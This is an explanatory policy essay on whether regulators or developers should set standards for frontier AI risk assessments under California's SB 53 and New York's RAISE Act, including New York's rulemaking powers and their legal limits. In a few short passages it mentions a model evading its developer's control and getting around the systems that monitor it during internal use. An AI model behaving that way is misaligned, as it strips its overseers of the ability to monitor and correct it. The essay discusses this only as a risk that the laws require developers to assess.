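# Who should write the standards for AI risk assessments: regulators or developers

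## What AI developers must assess and report today

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human direction, or escape its developer's control. Several US states now require the largest developers to assess and report on these risks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027.

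The legislators specified which subjects a developer must cover but left the method almost entirely to the company. A government office with power to make rules, the developers themselves, or some mixture of the two will end up writing the detailed standards. Choosing between them takes some knowledge of what an assessment involves and what the statutes already require.

Several AI companies voluntarily wrote safety frameworks before legislatures acted. A safety framework is a developer's own document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and both statutes call it a "frontier AI framework". In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington research institute CSIS, counts 20 signatories and compares the commitments with six state bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice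 and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess the model's risks and take measures to reduce them. The most demanding state bills failed, while those that mirrored company practice became law. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained a provision for shutting models down completely. A year later he signed the lighter SB 53.

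New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed a chapter amendment, a bill that revises a law the governor has already approved. The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with text that closely follows California's law, often word for word.

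### How a developer assesses a model

A risk assessment is a written judgement of how likely and how severe the harms from a model are, and whether the safeguards are adequate. The developer first writes capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous. For biological weapons, a threshold might be that the model can guide someone with an ordinary biology degree through producing a known pathogen.

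The developer then tests the model against that description. Testers might give the model exam questions, ask specialists to spend days trying to extract a working protocol, or run a trial comparing volunteers who plan a task using the model with volunteers who have only a search engine. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or its training to refuse dangerous requests may have hidden what it could do. Readers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability.

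If the model crosses the threshold, or the developer can't rule out that it does, the developer next examines the safeguards. These might include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, and security for the model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Managers then decide whether to release the model, release it to a few customers, hold it back, or use it inside the company. At release, the developer publishes a summary, often in a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests, results and safeguards.

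A developer's internal use of its own model, including before release, calls for a somewhat different assessment. No malicious customer is involved, but staff may give the model access to the company's code and computers, possibly including the systems that monitor it.

### Who and what the statutes cover

Both statutes apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to large frontier developers. A business that only builds on someone else's model has none of these duties, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out.

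The two states also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it must come from the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model. The harm must also be very large: a single incident, in which the model plays a material part, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of these things in that incident:

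- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Because the harm must come from one incident, a million small frauds would presumably not qualify, however large the combined losses.

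The legislators put numbers on severity here but not on likelihood. The only requirement for likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material", which could describe a one-in-ten chance or, for a harm this large, perhaps a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

Both statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the third party receives it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A model that an outside laboratory is testing is therefore not deployed. Neither statute defines internal use, so it is unclear whether the developer is using the model internally during the testing.

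### The duties the two states share

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. In both states the framework must address the same ten subjects:

- incorporating national, international and industry standards;
- setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model reaches them;
- applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
- reviewing assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it "extensively" inside the company;
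- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs fresh disclosures;
- securing unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone;
- internal governance to make sure all this happens;
- assessing and managing the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

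The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need to include only basic items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains the required information satisfies the duty.

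Developers report assessments of internal use to the state, not to the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send a summary of any such assessments it has made to California's Office of Emergency Services or to New York's new office in its Department of Financial Services. California lets the developer specify the alternative schedule, while New York's office must agree to it. The statutes set no minimum number of assessments, so how often a company examines its internal use depends on what it promised in its framework.

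Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Both states excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

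In both California and New York, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (reproduced by Public.Law) sets them at up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties in New York's original RAISE Act were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue, though a single course of conduct could involve several violations.

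The states do differ on some points, such as the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster treat the two states' framework requirements as identical, which is nearly right. California's act, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. Section 1421 of New York's RAISE Act requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. The difference in wording is small, but a framework that lacks detail could fail New York's requirement, and in both states a large frontier developer that publishes a non-compliant document is liable to a penalty.

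### What the developer decides

The company picks the thresholds, which Section 1421 refers to as "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". It also picks the tests and decides how much risk is acceptable, since neither statute forbids releasing a model, whatever its assessed risk. The transparency report summarises assessments that the company conducted under its own framework, so the report's contents depend on what the company wrote in that framework.

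Suppose two companies train equally capable models. The first sets its biological threshold at the ability to give help that a biology graduate could use. It pays specialists to probe the model for two months, and it promises in its framework not to release any model above the threshold until an outside reviewer has approved the safeguards. The second company sets its threshold at the ability to give help that would speed up a state weapons laboratory. It tests the model with a multiple-choice exam and commits in its framework only to having managers "consider" the results. Both companies have addressed thresholds, tests and release decisions, though in New York someone could argue that the second framework is not detailed enough. The second company can release its model and truthfully report that the model stayed below the threshold. If the first company releases its model a week before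 the reviewer finishes, it has broken its own framework and faces a penalty, even though its model is probably better protected.

The first company could avoid this by changing the framework before the release. No official has to approve the change, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders would at least see what it had done.

The duty to follow one's own framework still has force. When frameworks were purely voluntary, a company that ignored its own risked mainly embarrassment. Now the Attorney General can take it to court for doing so, or for giving a misleading account of its compliance. But the duty can't make two companies' reports comparable, which legislators seem to have wanted too. In the findings at the head of its bill, the New York State Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" because not all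 developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. SB 53 has almost the same sentence. The provisions that follow, however, standardise only the headings of a framework and let each company decide what goes under them.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to use third-party evaluators, and California's SB 53 gained a similar requirement in July 2025, but CSIS found that the final texts of both bills left this out. Developers in those states must describe how they use third parties and disclose how far those parties were involved, but they are not required to use any. Illinois made independent audits compulsory in SB 315.

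### Statute, regulation and guidance

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are statutes, laws that a legislature passes and a governor signs. More detailed standards could instead be regulations or guidance. A statute can give an agency power to adopt regulations through rulemaking, a procedure that normally includes a period for public comment on a draft. A regulation is legally binding on companies as long as it stays within the power that the statute grants. Guidance is an agency's published advice on how to comply. It doesn't bind anyone by itself, but a cautious company will usually follow it.

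The RAISE Act requires developers to file a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. Guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets a deadline of 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that files on day 40 has departed from the guidance, but the state would still have to show that it breached the statute. If the department had set the same deadline in a valid regulation, the late filing would itself be the breach.

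California and New York give their agencies very different powers to write such rules. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations only to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's own. The state's Department of Technology must start recommending updates to the definitions of covered developers and models by January 2027, but it can't adopt them itself. New York's office may adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the whole RAISE Act, a broader power than the Californian agency has, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. One obvious use of that power would be to specify what the quarterly summary must include, because the act contains no such list.

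## What a standard can specify, and who can write it

If New York's office wrote that list, developers would know what the quarterly summary must contain, but they would still choose and run the tests behind it and decide what to do about the results. Who writes the standard is a separate question from who performs the assessment, who checks it, and who decides how much risk is acceptable, though these questions are easily confused.

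In American meat processing, the government writes the rule and each company analyses its own hazards. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a rule, issued by the US Department of Agriculture in 1996, that lists the steps of a hazard analysis. Each processor goes through its production line stage by stage, finds the points where it can control contamination, and sets a limit at each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature. Government inspectors check the plan and the records, and may take their own samples. The processor makes the initial decision about acceptable risk and doesn't need approval for its plan, but the department has the final say and can penalise the processor later if the plan falls short or if it ships contaminated food.

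AI regulators could also have a government laboratory test a model against the developer's own thresholds, or have the developer run a government-designed test while a private auditor watched. People who complain that AI companies mark their own homework mostly object to who performs and checks the assessment. A government-written test wouldn't satisfy them if company staff ran it and nobody else checked the results.

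Testing a model takes technical skill, and many of the people who have it work for developers. But that skill gives a biologist or an engineer no special authority on what risk is acceptable, such as whether the public should bear a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths in exchange for a better model. Someone could reasonably want developers to write the test methods and a legislature or agency to set the limit on risk.

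### The layers of a standard

A standard for risk assessments can fix at least seven things. The government can take each of them or leave it to the company.

| Layer | What it settles, for biological weapons | Who settles it now in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess | Whether and when the developer must test for this risk | The statute requires a framework that covers assessment; the company sets the frequency |
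| Risks covered | Which weapons count, and how large the harm must be | The statute |
| Thresholds | How much help, and to whom, makes a model dangerous | The company |
| Test methods | Exam questions, probing by specialists or a trial with volunteers | The company |
| Scoring rules | What counts as a success, and how to treat an unclear result | The company |
| Report format | Which figures to give, and how to present them | The statute lists topics for the public report, but not for the quarterly summary |
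| Sign-off | Who inside the company answers for the report | The company, in its account of internal governance |

A government could achieve quite a lot by fixing only the report format. In a hypothetical trial, 40 volunteers plan a laboratory task with the model and another 40 plan it with only a search engine. Twelve people in the first group succeed, and eight in the second. The developer could truthfully report that the model raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, that it raised the rate by half, or that the trial found no statistically significant effect. A rule requiring the developer to state the size of each group, the number of successes in each and the definition of success would let readers work out all three results, while leaving the developer free to use a different test.

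A standard that specifies the test but not the scoring would accomplish less than one that specifies both. If two developers ran the same test but only one counted a half-finished plan as a success, their figures would look comparable when they weren't. Similarly, a threshold such as "able to help a novice" means little until somebody decides how to measure the help.

### Four forms of rule

Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government intervenes. A prescriptive rule, which they call "technology-based", applies when the company acts and specifies the technology or steps it must use. A performance-based rule sets a required result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the company decide how to meet it. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. The company must analyse its own risks and write a plan to control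 them, and it usually has to follow the plan.

Enforced self-regulation adds government approval to company-written rules. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) proposed that each company write rules to suit its own circumstances and send them to an agency, which would approve them or return them as too weak. Citizens' groups could comment at this point. An independent compliance group inside the company would do most of the inspecting, and government inspectors would mainly check that the group was independent and tough enough. Breaking the approved rules would be punishable by law. If managers overruled the compliance group, its director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability.

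Braithwaite's case rested partly on how little government inspectors see. In 1968, an American association of securities dealers inspected 45 percent of its members, while the following year the federal regulator inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside it. An American drug company sent three inspectors from headquarters to an Australian factory it owned twice a year, unannounced, for over a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. In these industries, inspectors broadly knew what to look for, which is less true of AI. Braithwaite also doubted that companies would act on their own inspectors' findings if doing so cost them money, so he wanted the government to approve and enforce the rules.

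This overlaps with management-based regulation, because Coglianese and Lazer say the government may approve a company's plan under a management-based rule too. The useful distinction is whether an official has to approve the company's rules before they take effect. California and New York don't require that approval, so both states' framework requirements are management-based.

### One requirement in all four forms

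Suppose the government wants developers to assess whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon.

In the prescriptive form, the agency designs the test. Before release, the developer must recruit 600 adults with no laboratory training and assign half of them at random to use the model. Everyone plans the same harmless stand-in task, and graders score the plans with the agency's marking sheet, without knowing who used the model. Developers' results would then be roughly comparable. But the agency would have designed the trial with certain models in mind, so it might be much better suited to a model that answers questions than to one that operates laboratory equipment.

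A performance-based rule could apply to either the assessment or the model. If it applied to the assessment, the agency might accept any method that would detect a rise in novices' success rate from 20 to 30 percent at least four times out of five. A volunteer trial would need roughly 290 people in each group to meet that requirement at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the rule applied to the model, it might forbid release if the model raises a novice's chance of success by more than a stated amount, which would also set how much risk is acceptable.

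Either way, the agency must be able to tell whether the developer has achieved the result. Braithwaite mentions a drug-company manager who slipped weak samples into his laboratory's work to see if the staff would notice. An agency could try something similar by giving a developer's testers a model whose abilities the agency already knew.

A management-based rule would require the developer to write a plan that identifies how a novice might misuse the model, specifies a threshold and tests, and names the people who act on the results. The developer would have to follow the plan and revise it regularly, but could choose the 600-person trial or a multiple-choice exam as a test.

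With enforced self-regulation, the developer would write the same plan but send it to the agency, which could reject one that relied on the exam alone. After approval, skipping a test would break the law. Eight developers might still have eight different approved protocols. Braithwaite thought this variety could be an advantage, since an agency could demand more from companies that could comply more cheaply. Variety is less attractive if the reports are meant to let people compare models.

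### When each form works

According to Coglianese and Lazer, prescriptive rules work best when companies operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, because the government can then find a method that suits everyone. Performance-based rules need an outcome that the government can measure at reasonable cost. If neither condition holds, the company's knowledge of its own operations becomes more valuable, and the case for a management-based rule gets stronger.

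Frontier AI seems to fit this last description. The outcome that matters is avoiding a rare disaster, and a regulator can't learn much from the fact that one hasn't happened. The few developers do broadly similar things, but their methods change from one model to the next. Coglianese and Lazer count change over time as a kind of variety, so having few companies doesn't by itself make prescription easy.

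They also warn that a company may plan badly or ignore its plan. In their model, planning costs the company C, and carrying out the plan yields a payoff M. The company has only an expected payoff, E(M), until it has done the planning, when it learns M. If E(M) is greater than C and M turns out to be positive, the company will plan and follow through without any law. If C is greater than E(M) but M would be positive, the government needs to compel only the planning, because the company will then learn that M is positive and carry out the plan.

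A Massachusetts law required companies to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but didn't require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That figure is self-reported and could include facilities that carried out only a few of their projects. Companies may also have had a financial reason to act, since using fewer chemicals can save money.

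Discovering that a model can help make a weapon is less likely to save the developer money, and it may have to delay the release or pay for more safeguards, so M will often be negative. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common cases are probably those where the government must compel both planning and follow-through, and AI assessments seem to be one of them. They add that punishing companies only for failing to carry out their plans gives them a reason to plan less and to hide what they find. California and New York reduce this problem by making the framework compulsory, though a company can still promise little in it.

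### Committee standards and guidance that everyone follows

The four forms classify a rule by what it requires, regardless of who wrote it. Authorship and form need to be kept separate when a law adopts a consensus standard, a document that a committee of companies, officials and other specialists has agreed at a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The committee writes the text, and the legislature makes it binding. A list of compulsory tests is prescriptive whether a committee or a ministry wrote it, and a standard on how to organise risk management would become a management-based rule if a law adopted it.

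Control over a standard depends on who can change it. If a law adopts the text as it stood on a certain date, later editions don't bind anyone until officials adopt them. If the law adopts the standard "as amended", the committee that writes it can change companies' legal duties without officials' approval.

The European Union has an intermediate arrangement called a presumption of conformity. If a company follows a standard from an officially appointed body, regulators presume that it complies with the law. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to demonstrate compliance some other way. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that regulators can keep the power to decide whether a standard earns the presumption. They might want that power if industry dominates the committee that wrote the standard.

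American AI developers can already make a consensus standard binding on themselves. If a developer writes in its framework that it will follow a standard in full, California and New York can enforce that commitment.

Guidance can also blur the categories. Food-safety regulators published nonbinding guides with example hazards and responses, while the rule itself let each processor choose its own limits and methods. If every processor copied the examples, the formally management-based rule would be close to prescriptive in practice, and whoever drafted the guide would effectively have written the standard. A processor with a better idea could still lawfully depart from the guide, but it would need the confidence to defend its plan to an inspector. Agencies can usually revise guidance faster than regulations, which makes it a convenient way to write standards, but this is partly because they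 skip steps, such as public comment, that let outsiders object.

### What detail costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats how much detail to supply in advance as a choice between rules and standards. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, as in "report within 72 hours". With a standard, the law requires a company to "report promptly", and a court or official decides afterwards whether it did. Technical standards tend to be very detailed, almost the opposite of Kaplow's kind, so "general standard" is a safer name for his.

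A rule usually takes more work to write than a general standard, because the government has to do the research in advance, including for situations that may never arise. A general standard takes more work to use, because each company has to guess what it requires, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and an official later has to work out whether the guess was right. Rules therefore make more sense for things that happen often. Millions of people drive every day, so it is worth working out a speed limit in advance.

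In an invented example for AI reports, a detailed rule costs 10 units to write and 0.2 units per assessment, counting both the company's costs and the regulator's. A general standard costs 1 unit to write and 0.5 units per assessment. After n assessments, the rule has cost 10 + 0.2n and the general standard 1 + 0.5n. The totals are equal when 0.3n = 9, which is at 30 assessments.

If eight developers file every quarter, they produce 32 assessments in a year. The rule then costs 16.4 units, slightly less than the general standard's 17. But if the rule is obsolete after six months, it has covered only 16 assessments and cost 13.2 units, compared with 9 for the general standard. Writing a new rule from scratch for the second half of the year would bring the year's total for rules to 26.4 units.

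The comparison depends heavily on the cost of revising the rule. If each six-monthly update costs 3 units rather than 10, the detailed rule becomes cheaper by the end of the second year, at 31.8 units against 33. An agency can also write detailed rules only for the parts that are likely to last. A requirement to state how many hours testers spent on a model will probably be as useful in three years as it is now, while a list of approved test questions may be out of date when the next model is released.

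Kaplow's analysis covers compliance as well as cost, since companies are more likely to do what the law requires if they can find out cheaply what that is. The example also leaves out the harm from a bad assessment, which could be far larger than all the costs it includes. A rule that made developers even somewhat less likely to miss a dangerous ability would be worth far more than 10 units. But if the rule tied them to a test that couldn't detect the ability, it might be worse than having no rule.

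Kaplow (2012) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* that how detailed a requirement is and when its content is decided are separate choices. A rule written in advance can be crude, such as one deadline for every kind of report, while a court applying a general standard afterward can draw very fine distinctions. An agency can therefore write requirements in advance and keep them short.

### Which requirements to make specific first

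Schuett and colleagues apply similar reasoning to frontier AI and conclude that different requirements need different amounts of detail. They use "principles" for general requirements, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and "rules" for specific ones, with many positions in between. They first ask how specific each requirement should be at most. The answer depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and whether companies' interests match the public's. They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards committee should supply the detail, given what each knows, how fast it can make changes, what its incentives are, and whether anyone can oversee it.

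They go through nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper. For testing, they recommend keeping the requirements general at every level, including in voluntary standards, because best practices did not yet exist when they wrote and because drawing out everything a model can do takes knowledge held mainly by the people who built it. A law might specify which kinds of ability to test for and that the results should inform the decision to release, without dictating a procedure.

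They reach the opposite conclusion about reporting requirements, which they think should be quite specific. Governments already have a fairly clear idea of what information to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold some of it, including to protect their intellectual property. A regulator can write these requirements itself, because collecting information is ordinary work for a regulator and it is less likely than a standards committee to be swayed by industry.

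Schuett and colleagues want regulators and independent third parties to watch closely how companies apply the principles, even while testing requirements stay general. Before deploying a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would meanwhile build their own expertise, and the requirements would probably become more specific over time.

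American nuclear regulation moved in the other direction, from specific requirements towards more general ones. The shift began in the 1990s, after the detailed approach had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this example. Nuclear technology originated in the military, so regulators initially knew more than industry did, whereas in AI the companies know more.

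They list seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that someone who disputes them might prefer more rules. The assumptions are that:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly;
- many safety practices are new;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
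- regulators are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

The fourth assumption would normally favour tighter rules, so a lot depends on the sixth, which is plausible up to a point. An official reviewing one company's assessment has to consider only a particular model and set of tests, while someone writing a rule has to anticipate every model and test it will cover. But an official who couldn't design a decent test may also struggle to tell a thorough test from a superficial one, particularly if the developer controls what the official sees. In that case, general principles would give developers a lot of freedom and the public little protection. Whether the sixth assumption holds depends heavily on whom the agency can hire and what it can demand to see.

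California and New York have mostly done what Schuett and colleagues advise on testing, but less of what they advise on oversight and reporting. By their reasoning, New York's office could now list what belongs in the quarterly summary, before anyone agrees on the best way to test a model.

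## What New York's AI office may require

Whether the office could make such a list binding depends mainly on section 1429 of the RAISE Act. The head of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) answers to the Superintendent of Financial Services, who regulates New York's banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) reproduces section 1429 in full. The section has two sentences, and the second is hard to interpret.

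### The power to adopt and the power to consider

The section begins by authorizing the office to "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". This is an ordinary grant of rulemaking power, limited mainly by the word "implement", which means that a rule must carry out something already in the act. "As needed" lets the office judge when a rule is necessary, so a developer would struggle to overturn one merely by arguing that it was unnecessary.

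The other sentence concerns requirements that the act doesn't contain. If the office determines that doing so will facilitate safety and transparency, it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements". The examples are information following a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office. (The middle example could mean plans for sharing information, or it could mean handing over safety plans.)

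The office has the power to consider a requirement, but it is unclear whether it also has the power to impose one. A developer's lawyer would argue that it doesn't, because section 1422 says the office "may adopt regulations" that recognise federal incident-reporting rules, and the legislators presumably meant something weaker by "consider" than by "adopt". Even if the lawyer is right, the office could study an extra requirement and then ask the legislature for it, because from January 2028 it must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with any changes to the act that it recommends.

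The office's lawyer would reply that an agency doesn't need permission to think about a requirement, so the narrow reading would leave the sentence with no effect, and courts try to avoid such readings. The condition about safety also makes little sense on the narrow reading, since merely thinking about a requirement doesn't make anyone safer. The section's heading, "Rulemaking authority", supports the broader reading.

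Section 1422 lets the office pass incident reports to other government bodies, then tells it to "consider transmitting" them to the Attorney General. "Consider" there means deciding whether to use a power the office already has. If it means the same in section 1429, the power to impose extra requirements comes from the office's general power to adopt rules. This reading only partly helps the office, because it's unclear how an *additional* requirement can implement the existing ones.

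The drafting history also slightly favours the office. Most of the act copies SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported of the governor's draft. But SB 53 has no equivalent of section 1429, so someone added it deliberately. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes an office that will "issue rules and regulations" but doesn't mention additional requirements.

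The broader reading is probably better, but DIGIT would be wise to tie a rule to an existing duty wherever it can. Even the broader reading covers only reporting and publication, so it wouldn't let the office order a developer to run a particular test or hold back a model.

### Existing duties that a rule could build on

The quarterly summary is the best candidate for a detailed rule. Section 1422 doesn't define "summary", so a regulation listing the facts a summary must include would be a fairly plain case of implementing the act.

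Section 1422 calls for a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, but only the developer's own framework determines how often it assesses that risk. A company that promises one assessment a year may have nothing to summarise in three of the four quarters.

DIGIT could narrow this gap without ordering any assessments. It could require a nil return, in which the developer states that it made no assessment that quarter and explains why. It could also use section 1421, which requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer handles each subject. DIGIT could specify by regulation that an account of internal-use assessment lacks detail unless it states how often the developer assesses and what would prompt an extra assessment. The developer would still choose the frequency but would have to publish it, and the Attorney General could then sue if the developer missed an assessment.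 This may be DIGIT's most useful power, and the same approach would work for the other nine subjects in the framework.

The timing of the summaries is harder to fix. Delaney writes in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. If a developer starts using a model on January 5 and releases it on February 20, the summary for that quarter is due by April 30 under the department's filing guidance, ten weeks after the release. The act itself sets the three-month interval, so a rule requiring an earlier report would have to rely on the phrase "may consider".

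The office, DIGIT, has some bargaining power over the schedule because developers need its agreement to use a different one. It could, for instance, accept half-yearly summaries only from companies that use its preferred template.

The act also has a geographic gap. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a limit that SB 53 doesn't spell out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A company that trains a model in Texas and lets only its California staff use it could argue that it owes New York no summary until it releases the model. That argument is weaker if the company's engineers in Manhattan also use the model.

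DIGIT has less control over what developers publish. A rule requiring a separate public form would contradict section 1421, which lets developers use a system card. The office could try a more modest rule that would define what a summary of test "results" includes and let developers put those figures in their system cards. If a developer objected that any system card satisfies the act, the office could point out that the clause protects only developers that publish "the information described", and that a regulation could clarify what that information is.

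### Registration and access to frameworks

Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The office sets the form of the statement, and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office".

Taken alone, those words would let DIGIT ask for almost anything, including the developer's risk thresholds. The developer must renew the statement every two years and whenever what it reported changes materially. If the statement listed thresholds, a developer that changed one would have to file again before it could lawfully keep operating.

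However, the items the section then lists are the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. Courts often read general words in light of the specific ones around them, so a judge might well conclude that the legislature had created a registration form rather than another risk report. DIGIT could probably ask which frontier models a company operates in New York, but demanding test results would be legally riskier.

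No clause in the act lets the office approve or reject a framework or set its thresholds. Section 1429 comes closest by suggesting that developers might have to send their frameworks to the office. Large developers must publish their frameworks anyway, so this would matter mainly if the office could get the unredacted versions, which the act gives it no express right to see.

Confidentiality would also be a problem. In the bill text on the New York State Senate website, section 1422 exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from the state's freedom of information law but doesn't mention frameworks. A developer might reasonably resist handing over an unredacted framework, because it would have to rely on that law's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to keep the framework confidential.

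### Penalties for breaking a regulation

Section 1427 lets the Attorney General seek a penalty when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" required "under this article". It's unclear whether this includes a document required only by a regulation. The state could argue that section 1429 is part of the article, so anything a valid regulation requires is also required under the article. The developer could answer that many statutes expressly punish violations of "this article or any regulation" made under it, and this one doesn't. Courts also tend to interpret penalty clauses narrowly.

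The doubt matters much less for a template than for a new report. The act requires the quarterly summary, so a summary that didn't follow a valid template arguably wouldn't be "compliant". If DIGIT ordered a follow-up report six months after every critical incident, only the regulation would require it. The office would therefore find it hardest to enforce the additional requirements it has the weakest power to impose.

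The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers confidential filings as well as public ones, because nothing in section 1421 limits it to publications. But it wouldn't help much against a company that left part of a form blank.

DIGIT can't bring any of these cases. Section 1428 lets it penalise companies for missing or false disclosure statements and unpaid costs. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a company $1,000 for each day the company fails to file its statement or correct false information, plus whatever the company owes. A company that stayed unregistered for a year would face $365,000 in daily penalties, on top of any other liability. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but the penalties in section 1427 apply only to large ones.

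### How New York makes a regulation

New York's State Administrative Procedure Act sets the steps for making a rule. The agency publishes a notice in the *State Register*, a weekly journal, and an account of the rule's expected costs and benefits. The public has at least 60 days to comment. If the agency then makes substantial changes, it publishes a revised version and allows another 45 days for comment. After answering the comments, it files the final rule with the Department of State, and the rule normally takes effect when notice of its adoption appears in the *Register*. An agency can skip the wait if this is necessary for public health, safety or general welfare, but an emergency rule lasts no more than 90 days unless the agency readopts it.

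Forms and explanatory guidance don't have to go through formal rulemaking if they have no legal effect of their own. But an agency can't exempt a binding rule by calling it guidance. In *Schwartfigure v. Hartnett* (1994), the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, held that the state's labor department needed formal rulemaking for a policy of recovering overpaid unemployment benefits at a fixed rate, whatever the claimant's circumstances. DIGIT's guidance that summaries are due within 30 days of a quarter's end could be challenged on the same ground if the state treated every later filing as a violation.

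### The limits from *Boreali v. Axelrod*

A rule can follow every step of the procedure and still fail because the agency had no business making it. The leading case is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). The state's Public Health Council had banned smoking in many indoor public places, relying on its statutory power to regulate matters that affect public health. Nobody seriously doubted that smoking was such a matter, but the Court of Appeals struck down the ban because the Council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. The court pointed to four circumstances:

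- The Council had made exceptions, for example for bars and small restaurants, on economic and social grounds that had nothing to do with health.
- It had written a whole scheme from scratch, when an agency's job is to fill in the details of a policy that legislators have chosen.
- Legislators had considered about 40 bills on smoking since 1975 and had repeatedly failed to agree.
- Drafting the ban had taken no special expertise in health.

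The court has since treated these as guidelines that judges can weigh differently from case to case. In 2014 it relied on them to strike down New York City's 16-ounce limit on servings of sugary drinks. In *LeadingAge New York v. Shah* (2018), it upheld the health department's limit on how much state money healthcare providers could spend on executives' pay, but struck down a limit on pay from other sources because it exceeded the department's authority. A court could similarly uphold one part of a DIGIT rule and strike down another.

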